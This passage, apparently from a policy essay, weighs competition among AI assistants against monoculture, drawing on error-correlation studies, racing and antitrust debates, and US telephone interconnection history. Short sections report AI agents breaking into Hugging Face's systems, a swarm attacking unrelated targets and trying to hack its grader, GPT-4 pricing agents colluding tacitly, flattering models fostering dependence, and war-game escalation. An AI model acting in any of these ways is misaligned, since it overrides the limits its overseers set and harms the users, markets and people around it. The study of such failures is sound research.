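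The argument from values assumes that assistants differ in ways people care about. Quirke and colleagues want users to be able to choose models by traits such as ethics and freedom from bias. But developers may be training their models toward similar standards. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of AI answers to open-ended requests, and found that models that rate other models' answers agreed less with people where people's tastes differed.

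Jiang and colleagues also compared the answers themselves, using 25 models and 100 requests that had no single right answer. On average, answers from different models scored 71% to 82% for similarity in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this scale exaggerates the likeness, because even answers that express different ideas score about 70% when they respond to the same request. Yet when they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time was among the least varied of their 12 topics. Changing the prompt produced more variety, which helps users who think to ask for it, but many will take the first answer.

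### How often different models make the same mistakes

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same errors. Having several providers should prevent this if their models fail in different ways.

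The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models may therefore be growing more alike as they improve.

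Shared mistakes limit what people can learn by asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. The formula is

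k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the two sentences in each pair were logically related. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

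By the same method, Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent opinions. This comparison favors people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and so could not count mistakes that most people share.

Results for particular companies vary widely between studies. Claude and Gemini were the most alike of Kohli's pairs, with a correlation of 0.60. On a different set of 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between them (0.12), while the other leading models correlated at 0.90 on average. A user therefore can't tell from the brands alone whether two assistants will make the same mistakes.

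### What a second opinion is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. Across 15 open-weight models, the correlation between errors, judged from the models' internal activity, was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in pairs from different families, only slightly less than the 9.8% in pairs within a family, and with another way of reading the activity the share was slightly higher across families.

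A short calculation shows why. If each model accepts a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept

p² + r × p(1 − p)

For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% |

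A second model would catch about two thirds of the first one's errors, but choosing it from another family adds only about one percentage point of protection. Accuracy matters more. Two models from the same family that each accepted only 5% of false claims would both accept just 2.0% of them.

Software experiments also suggest a partial benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models achieved less than half the improvement that would have been expected if their errors were unrelated.

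Some researchers think the evidence overstates how alike the models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared in one large dataset, though some remained in another. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' results, so a question that all the models missed because of a shared weakness would look hard. Even OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when the researchers examined them alone.

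When two assistants make the same mistake, the cause matters little to someone seeking a second opinion, but it matters for policy. A developer that worked differently could add variety if the models are alike because their developers use similar data and methods, but more developers won't help if the mistakes happen only because the questions are hard.

Burtch (2026) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* that similar wording need not mean similar ideas. The code in entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle has become more alike, but Burtch found no sign that contestants' approaches had converged.

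Even if all the models make the same mistakes, defenders of pluralism can still want several companies, because one firm could charge less than its rivals or refuse to sell its users' data. But these benefits go to people who can choose their assistant. A job applicant can't choose the one an employer uses to screen applications.

Kim and colleagues simulated this situation with real résumés and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that an AI model ranked highest. Even with 20 employers using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, however.

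Monoculture looked better in some respects in a second simulation, in which each employer could hire one person. When all employers used the same model, the people they hired got jobs they liked better, because favoured applicants could choose among many offers. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those recent models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

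## Can having several competing assistants make things worse?

Competition between assistants can make things worse in some ways. It can push companies to cut safety work, and every new provider adds another company that may be careless. But some of the dangers that people blame on competition would remain if one firm ran everything, and common rules could reduce most of the others without removing the competitors. However, companies that try to write such rules together may break antitrust law.

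### Racing to release

If a company spends longer testing its model, it releases the model later and may lose customers to a less careful rival. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes this as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if they all slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going.

Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth 100, and each can either test its new model for three months or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each expects to win half the market. If only one skips, it expects 80 and leaves 20 for the other. Each company that skips adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both companies 100. Their expected gains are then:

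| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A skips** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

Skipping the tests is worth 20 more to each company whatever the other does, so both skip, and each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both tested. A monopolist would test, because it would win the whole market anyway and skipping would only expose it to the accident. But a fine of more than 20 for skipping would also make both rivals test, so competition causes the race only when there is no such rule.

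The example also favors the monopolist, because it assumes that delay is the only drawback of testing and that the company pays for an accident. If the tests cost 15, a monopolist would skip them too, however much an accident might hurt the public.

There is some evidence of such a race. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In July 2026 senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, the Associated Press reported (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

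Still, companies sometimes do slow down alone. OpenAI paused training in summer 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay in November (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). These cases are weak tests of the theory because neither company seems to have lost its place as a result.

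Amodei responds to the racing argument by saying that companies can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, and he runs Anthropic, one of the competitors. Competition could plausibly improve practices that recruits, customers and journalists can see, but a company under pressure can cut safety work that outsiders never see. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

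### The least careful provider

For some kinds of harm, the worst provider matters much more than the average one. If nine assistants refuse to help someone with a cyberattack, the tenth may still agree.

If provider i has a probability pᵢ of causing a serious accident in a given year, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose nine careful providers each have a 0.1% chance of causing harm and a careless one has a 5% chance. The total risk is about 5.9%. Closing all nine careful providers would lower it only to 5%, while closing the careless one would lower it to 0.9%. Each firm adds some risk, but a minimum standard that the careless firm had to meet would reduce the total far more than merging the other nine.

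The argument for a single provider depends on the surviving firm being careful, but markets don't select for care. A firm may win partly because it skipped the tests, and its mistakes would then reach everyone. Even if one firm dominated consumer assistants, anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could go on running it.

Independent companies can also catch one another's failures. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. If one firm had owned both the agents and the systems they attacked, no outside company could have reported the intrusion to the police.

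### Harm from many agents together

Agents can cause harm together even if each behaves acceptably on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but fail to achieve it. After a cancelled flight, thousands of assistants might each reserve several seats as a precaution and leave later flights half empty. In conflict, agents with different goals make each other worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that harm others.

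In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether AI pricing agents would collude. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each could see past prices and its own sales and could leave itself notes, but the agents could not talk to each other. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and never suggested that they collude. In the basic version of the market, the competitive price would be about $1.47, while a monopoly would charge about $1.92 and earn roughly 50% more profit than the competing firms would together.

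The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and the agents charged more than the competitive price under both. One set included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. Without that reminder, prices were higher still, and the agents' notes showed more concern about starting a price war. A harmless-looking difference in wording could therefore lead a business to collude, and an antitrust authority would find no messages between the two sellers.

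Conflict can escalate in a similar way. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight AI agents play the leaders of imaginary countries, and repeated the exercise with five language models. All five showed some escalation, including arms races and, in rare cases, the use of nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and a war game gives only a rough idea of how a model would behave in a real crisis.

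In both experiments, every agent in a run used the same model. The danger comes from the number of agents, and a single firm can supply millions. The Hugging Face incident also involved one company's agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

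Competing firms can collude more easily when they share a single supplier. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, and alleged that it helped them align their prices.

Supporters of a single provider are right that a firm running every agent could see all their dealings at once, while each of ten firms would see only a part. Models with shared blind spots may also fail at the same time. The shared clearinghouses that Kapoor and colleagues propose would restore some of that overall view, but only if every provider had to report to them.

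### Competing by flattery and advertising

Competition serves users badly when they prefer something that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

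Freedom to switch between assistants protects people only from faults they dislike, which weakens the usual defence of having several. An honest assistant could lose users to a flattering one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the assistant too flattering. The company later explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

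A monopolist could train its model on the same ratings, and if it sold advertisements it would still want people to spend more time with its product, though it would have less to lose by being blunt. Competition can help with advertising, because most people can recognise a labelled advertisement. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic responded with a campaign promising to keep Claude free of them. Hidden advertising is closer to flattery because it is harder to recognise, and users would need a disclosure rule to protect them from it however many firms there were.

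### One project instead of several

Some people who worry about racing want a single project to develop the most advanced AI, but they disagree about its purpose. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The *Multinational AGI Consortium* proposal (2023) by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis aims for caution by having one international body develop advanced AI while a global moratorium stops everyone else from doing so.

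Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined a national version of this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, but it could intensify the race with China, which might respond with a larger effort of its own. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer sites to defend and more government help, but foreign spies would try harder to get in.

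Forethought tentatively concluded that merging AI developers into a single project would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing developers have to offer customers reasonable terms, and none can easily get far ahead. The leaders of a single project would face neither constraint.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how people could abuse such power. Someone who tries to overthrow a government needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI that replaces them could remove this obstacle. A head of state might openly staff the military with systems that obey only him. A developer might hide a secret loyalty in a model that other institutions then adopt. Or a small group might keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The report recommends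 that developers give several parties access to their strongest systems, let auditors search for hidden loyalties, and train models to refuse to help with a coup.

Having several projects means that several groups might try to seize power, but each would face rivals with comparable systems. This protection lasts only while their systems remain comparable, so it would fail if one laboratory used AI to speed up its own research and left the others behind.

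A single project could still supply many assistants by licensing its model to many companies. But those companies would all depend on its terms, which is what total capture means. Centralising development would therefore remove the risk of a race but produce the outcome that interoperability is supposed to prevent. A binding safety rule could slow the race with less of a downside.

### When competitors agree on safety

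Competitors could in principle write such a rule themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them, and agreements to limit output are usually among these. Felstead observes that a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

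The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which testers check models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would halt another's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

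A safety defense might not succeed in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but few companies would want to spend years in litigation to test this.

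The issue reached court in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei published a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which it could do alone. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. For the second step, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman then said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and that a colleague confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

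On September 18, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes the subscriptions less valuable, and they want an injunction and triple damages. They rely on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their case seems weakest on whether general expressions of support amount to an agreement, since none of the statements Stan and Huamani describe sets a limit or a date.

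Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. That concern is reasonable, because a pause that stopped everyone's progress would also keep the leading companies ahead.

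In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety agreements that slow new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another suggested working through a standards organisation under existing law. The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected answers without a count, so they give only a rough idea of expert opinion.

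Several of the experts favoured business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letters could make modest cooperation easier. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only publicly available ones, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may discourage joint tests of unreleased models. But a letter would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, or state attorneys general from suing.

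Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind careless providers that refuse to join a voluntary pact. In June 2026 he saw no sign of such a law. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than start-ups, so imposing the same duties on every developer might leave fewer competitors.

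## What did interconnection do to monopoly in the telephone network?

Interconnection first helped build the US telephone monopoly and later helped weaken it. In the years before the First World War, the Bell System (AT&T and its local companies) absorbed much of its competition by connecting with it. From the 1950s, courts and regulators made Bell accept other companies' equipment and then their long-distance services, and its monopoly gradually weakened. The results depended on who set the terms of connection and which parts of the network those terms covered.

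### Growth without connections

Bell's last basic patent expired in January 1894. Thousands of independent telephone companies then entered the business, and Bell refused to connect with them. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) describes a typical case, in which an independent company in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, asked to use Bell's lines so that its customers could call Lexington, about thirty miles away. Bell refused, so the company had to build its own line or do without one. Bell relied on court rulings that railroads and telegraph companies had to serve the public but not their competitors. Many independents didn't want connections either, because they hoped to replace Bell.

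Because the networks were separate, anyone who needed to reach everybody had to have a telephone from each company. In Louisville in 1902, 23% of subscribers did. But competition also lowered prices and sped up growth. Gabel and Weiman (1998), in *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies*, found that the average price of Bell's local service fell from over $70 a year in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. The number of telephones per thousand people grew by 23.7% a year until 1907, compared with 9.7% in the decade before. By 1907 the independents had almost half of all telephones.

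Mueller argues that the lack of interconnection helped spread the telephone, which is almost the opposite of the usual lesson that a dominant network will crush its rivals unless the law makes it connect with them. Because the networks were separate, a company that ran a line to a new village gained customers whom its rival's subscribers could not call. In the compatibility model, this is the case where θ is zero and each firm keeps the whole benefit of its own size. Bell and its rivals therefore raced to cover the country, including places that Bell had ignored. By 1920, 39% of farms had a telephone, compared with 30% of all households.

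The record supports Mueller more clearly on the value of rivalry than on the value of refusing to connect. Bell's monopoly had left much demand unmet, so the telephone would probably have spread quickly after 1894 in any case. Farms had more telephones in states where independents were strong, but by Mueller's figures the independents' strength explains only about 13% of the variation between states, while the average value of a farm explains 29%. Still, the independents' growth shows that rivals can survive a dominant firm's refusal to connect when they can build what they need and many customers have no supplier yet.

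### Connection as a weapon

Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907 and wanted a single national system under Bell's control. About half of the independent companies' telephones were in places that Bell did not serve. Vail offered these companies connections to Bell's network on easier terms than before and no longer required them to use Bell's telephones. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell rose from 300,000 at the start of 1907 to 2.9 million at the start of 1914.

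This badly hurt the independents that competed with Bell directly, because they had relied on the same small companies to build a rival national network. The United States Telephone Company, for example, provided long-distance service to 800 exchanges, mostly in Ohio and Indiana. It had signed local companies to 99-year exclusive contracts, but Bell persuaded some of them to connect anyway, and United States Telephone failed to stop them in court. Bell also cut its long-distance prices in Ohio, and United States Telephone's owners soon sold the company.

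Bell set the price of connection by private contract. Gabel and Weiman report that its contracts limited the independents to small territories and that Bell pushed them to raise their rates. Bell and its connected companies had 63% of US telephones in 1907 and 85% in 1914. Over the same period, prices stopped falling and growth slowed to 5.1% a year. Growth would have slowed somewhat anyway, since most of the easy territory had been taken, but Gabel and Weiman also regard interconnection as a retreat from competition.

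Bell welcomed connections with companies that extended its reach and usually refused those that competed for the same customers. Mueller's history is therefore strong evidence against trusting a dominant firm to choose its partners, but weaker evidence against a law that makes it connect with everyone.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

In December 1913, facing an antitrust case and calls for public ownership, AT&T promised the US Department of Justice that it would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines. This agreement is known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the AT&T vice-president who signed it.

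Mueller shows that the last promise, to connect with independent exchanges, had almost no effect. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, while 95% of calls were shorter than that. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay the normal long-distance charge plus a ten-cent surcharge per call, two to three times the surcharge state regulators usually set. Its customers could call Bell's customers but could not receive calls from them. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew more slowly after the agreement than before.

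The ban on acquisitions mattered more, but the Justice Department soon began to waive it. Bell and an independent could swap territories, giving each a local monopoly while Bell's national share stayed the same. Voters and city councils often supported these deals because they were tired of needing two telephones. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if a federal regulator approved them, and by the mid-1920s the competing local networks had disappeared.

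### Two towns in Wisconsin

Wisconsin tried making competitors connect instead. In 1914 its Railroad Commission, which also regulated telephones, set connection terms for Bell and its local rivals in two towns. In La Crosse it required connections only for long-distance calls, with a surcharge of 5 to 15 cents depending on distance. In Janesville it also required the companies to connect local calls, for 5 cents each. Gabel and Weiman tracked the companies' shares of subscribers afterward.

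| | La Crosse | Janesville |
|---|---|---|
| Calls connected from late 1914 | Long-distance only | Long-distance and local |
| Bell's share in 1913 | 24.8% | 50.5% |
| Bell's share in 1915 | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| Bell's share in 1917 | 12.1% | 54.2% |
| Company that left | Bell, 1918 | The independent, 1921 |

In La Crosse, the order let customers of either company use Bell's long-distance network, so few had a reason to keep Bell's smaller local service. The order did not connect the two local networks to each other, so the larger one kept its advantage in size. In Janesville, people could call across the two networks, and neither company collapsed. The independent eventually left because the public had turned against having two companies.

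The comparison suggests that opening one layer can speed up tipping in another. But two towns are too few to be sure, and Bell had been losing customers in La Crosse since 1910, partly because it had withdrawn a cheap rate. The comparison also gives Mueller some support. Janesville's subscribers increased by about 7% a year in the four years before the connection and by less than 4% a year in the six years after it, although the First World War may explain part of the difference.

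### Other companies' equipment

For decades AT&T barred customers from attaching anything to its telephones that it had not supplied. The ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. Its maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, in December 1948. In its first decision, in 1951, the FCC leaned toward dismissing the complaint, according to *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States*. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

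AT&T changed its rules but still banned devices that linked its network to other systems. One of these was the Carterfone, a cradle that let someone on a telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found the device harmless and struck down the ban for all such equipment. Telephone companies could still exclude harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards.

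AT&T used that exception to keep much of its control. Its new rules of November 1968 required customers to put an AT&T protective device between the network and a rival's equipment, according to the online *History of Computer Communications*. AT&T also insisted on supplying the part that dialled, as the FCC noted when it reviewed the rules. In *Exactly What Was Carterfone?* (1992), Higdon, a telephone user, remembers paying $100 for installation and $5.50 a month to attach an answering machine. That is one person's recollection, but such a charge would have made a rival's cheap answering machine a poor bargain.

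The FCC eventually replaced AT&T's judgement with published technical criteria. Under its registration programme, anyone could plug in a device that met them, with no AT&T hardware in between. According to the same History of Computer Communications, the programme's procedures and specifications ran to 112 pages. AT&T appealed, and the FCC delayed the change for a year, until June 1977, more than 28 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission*, a federal appeals court upheld the programme, which covered telephones, answering machines, computer terminals and office switchboards.

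### Long distance and the break-up

A new long-distance company could avoid AT&T's lines between cities by using microwave radio, but its calls still had to begin and end on local lines, most of which belonged to Bell. MCI won the FCC's permission in 1969 to sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis, and in the mid-1970s it began offering ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC tried to stop this new service, but a federal appeals court overruled it and in 1978 made AT&T provide the connections. MCI paid less for them than AT&T contributed to local costs, but its customers had to dial many extra digits.

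The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1974, partly for obstructing such rivals. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The regional firms had to offer every long-distance company connections of equal quality and could not sell long-distance service between regions themselves. A federal judge supervised the settlement, and the FCC regulated the charges for access to local lines. The break-up also removed the local firms' incentive to favour AT&T.

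Even so, AT&T's share fell slowly. When customers voted on which long-distance company to use, most stayed with AT&T (Los Angeles Times, *Equal Access Voting Ends Sunday*). In 1987 MCI had about 10% of the market, Sprint 6% and hundreds of small companies 4% (Los Angeles Times, *FCC Asked to Ease Grip on AT&T Long-Distance Rates*), which left AT&T with about 80%. Its share of revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to just under half in 1997 (FCC 1999).

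Equal connections only partly explain AT&T's decline. Shepherd and Graniere (1990) concluded that regulation had sped it up considerably by preventing AT&T from matching or undercutting its rivals' prices. Regulation also explains much of the early fall in prices. In the Los Angeles Times' *Rivals Wince in Pain as FCC Squeezes AT&T*, a consumer group said interstate long-distance rates had fallen 15% to 30% since 1984, but local charges had risen 40% and the average household's bill 20%. The consultant Lee Selwyn attributed all of the long-distance savings to regulators, who had moved part of the cost of local lines from long-distance companies to telephone customers.

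### The 1996 Act and the price of access

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone networks to competitors. Established local companies had to connect with competitors, let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies, and sell their services to competitors at wholesale prices. They also had to lease out parts of their networks separately, which is called unbundling. The FCC chose the pricing method for these parts, and state regulators set the rates. Each rate was based on what the part would cost in an efficient network built with current technology, plus a reasonable share of common costs.

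Mueller objects to this kind of pricing because it makes a company that has spent heavily to reach more people share the benefit with rivals for little more than the cost of the wires. He compares it to making software companies charge only for the disk. The economists William Baumol and Robert Willig proposed an alternative that adds to the charge the profit the network's owner loses when a rival takes the customer.

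Suppose a company charges 10 cents for a call. The local connection costs it 2 cents and the long-distance part costs 3, so it makes a profit of 5. A rival that can rent the local connection for 2 cents can undercut the company even if its long-distance costs are 4 cents, since its total cost is 6. Under Baumol and Willig's rule, the rival would pay 7 cents for the connection, so it could undercut the company only if its long-distance costs were below 3. The rule keeps out less efficient rivals and protects the reward for building a network. But if the 5 cents is a monopoly profit, the rule protects that too, and callers keep paying about 10 cents.

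The Act's leasing rules brought in competitors, but many of them depended on those rules. By the end of 2004, new local companies had a little under a fifth of US local lines, most of them leased or resold. That year a federal appeals court struck down important parts of the leasing rules, and the FCC then phased out the package that competitors had used to serve most homes. AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven regional firms, bought AT&T and took its name, and Verizon, the successor to two others, bought MCI soon afterwards. By the end of 2006 the seven had merged into three.

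The duty to connect did not prevent these mergers, but it helped companies that had their own lines or radio masts, such as cable and mobile operators. They could offer telephone service from the first day because their customers could call other companies' customers.

### What keeping a number did to prices

Number portability is the best-measured of these reforms. In theory it could raise or lower prices. A company can't overcharge customers who are free to leave, but it also has less reason to offer discounts to new customers who may not stay.

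Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* studied toll-free numbers, which businesses print on their advertisements and are reluctant to change. Until May 1993, the three digits after "800" determined which company carried the call, so a business that switched companies lost its number. Viard examined 219 contracts between AT&T and large businesses from 1990 to 1994. Contracts without toll-free service served as a control group because number portability did not affect them.

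After allowing for costs and for differences between contracts, Viard found that prices fell by 7.8% on contracts with toll-free service and did not change significantly on the others. Part of the fall came after the FCC announced the change but before it took effect in May 1993. Because toll-free calls made up only part of each contract, Viard estimated that their own price fell by more, about 14%. MCI's toll-free prices fell as well. The technology had been available since 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed the savings by six years.

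For mobile phones the effect seems to have been smaller. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) compared US mobile plans before and after November 2003, when carriers had to start letting customers keep their numbers when they switched. Allowing for each plan's features, prices fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Without the first two months and the last month of the data, the fall was only 2.1%. All the cities made the change at the same time, so there was no control group, and other events could explain some of the fall.

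Portability also helped a large company. Verizon had the best service ratings and was already the largest carrier in 14 of the 25 cities surveyed, and it gained 1.3 percentage points of market share on average. AT&T's mobile business had the worst ratings and lost 4.2 points, even though the two companies had cut prices by almost the same percentage.

### How far the comparison with AI assistants goes

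The comparison with AI assistants works best for bottlenecks. MCI could build its own long-distance network but needed AT&T's local lines, much as an assistant company can build or rent a good model but needs Android to reach many phone users. Google runs both Android and a competing assistant, so it has the same conflict of interest that AT&T had before 1984.

The dispute over telephone equipment is even closer to the situation with AI assistants. A phone maker or an airline can cite security when it refuses an outside assistant, and the concern may be genuine, as AT&T's sometimes was. The FCC made progress once it published a test that any manufacturer could try to pass. A test for assistants would be harder to write. Engineers could measure whether a device sent too much voltage down a line, but an assistant with a customer's password might book the wrong flight only once in a thousand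 attempts, and an update could suddenly change that rate.

Bell's connections with rural companies suggest that having many partners is poor evidence of an open market. A leading assistant could sign up thousands of shops and airlines on its own terms while its platform shut out rival assistants, and its long list of partners would then be a sign of its power.

But a second telephone in Louisville meant another line and another subscription, while a second assistant can be a free download. Companies that make assistants also don't have to dig up streets to reach customers, so one that controls no phone or browser can still grow quickly, as Anthropic has. However, an assistant's memory of its user is much harder to move than a telephone number, which is a single entry in a shared database.

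Assistants also change faster than telephone calls did. Calls changed little over decades, so a rule about connecting them stayed useful even if it arrived late. Assistants gain new abilities within months, and each ability may need a kind of access that no existing rule mentions. The European Commission's Android order allows about a year for the changes, much less than the nine years between the Carterfone decision and direct connection. Even so, by the end of that year assistants may depend on a feature that the order does not cover.

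## Did open standards keep the web, email and messaging competitive?

Open standards kept it easy to start a website or an email service, but they did not stop a few firms from dominating browsers, search and mailboxes. The largest messaging services, by contrast, kept their networks closed, and the EU's attempt to make WhatsApp connect with rivals had produced only one small partner with group chats by December 2026.

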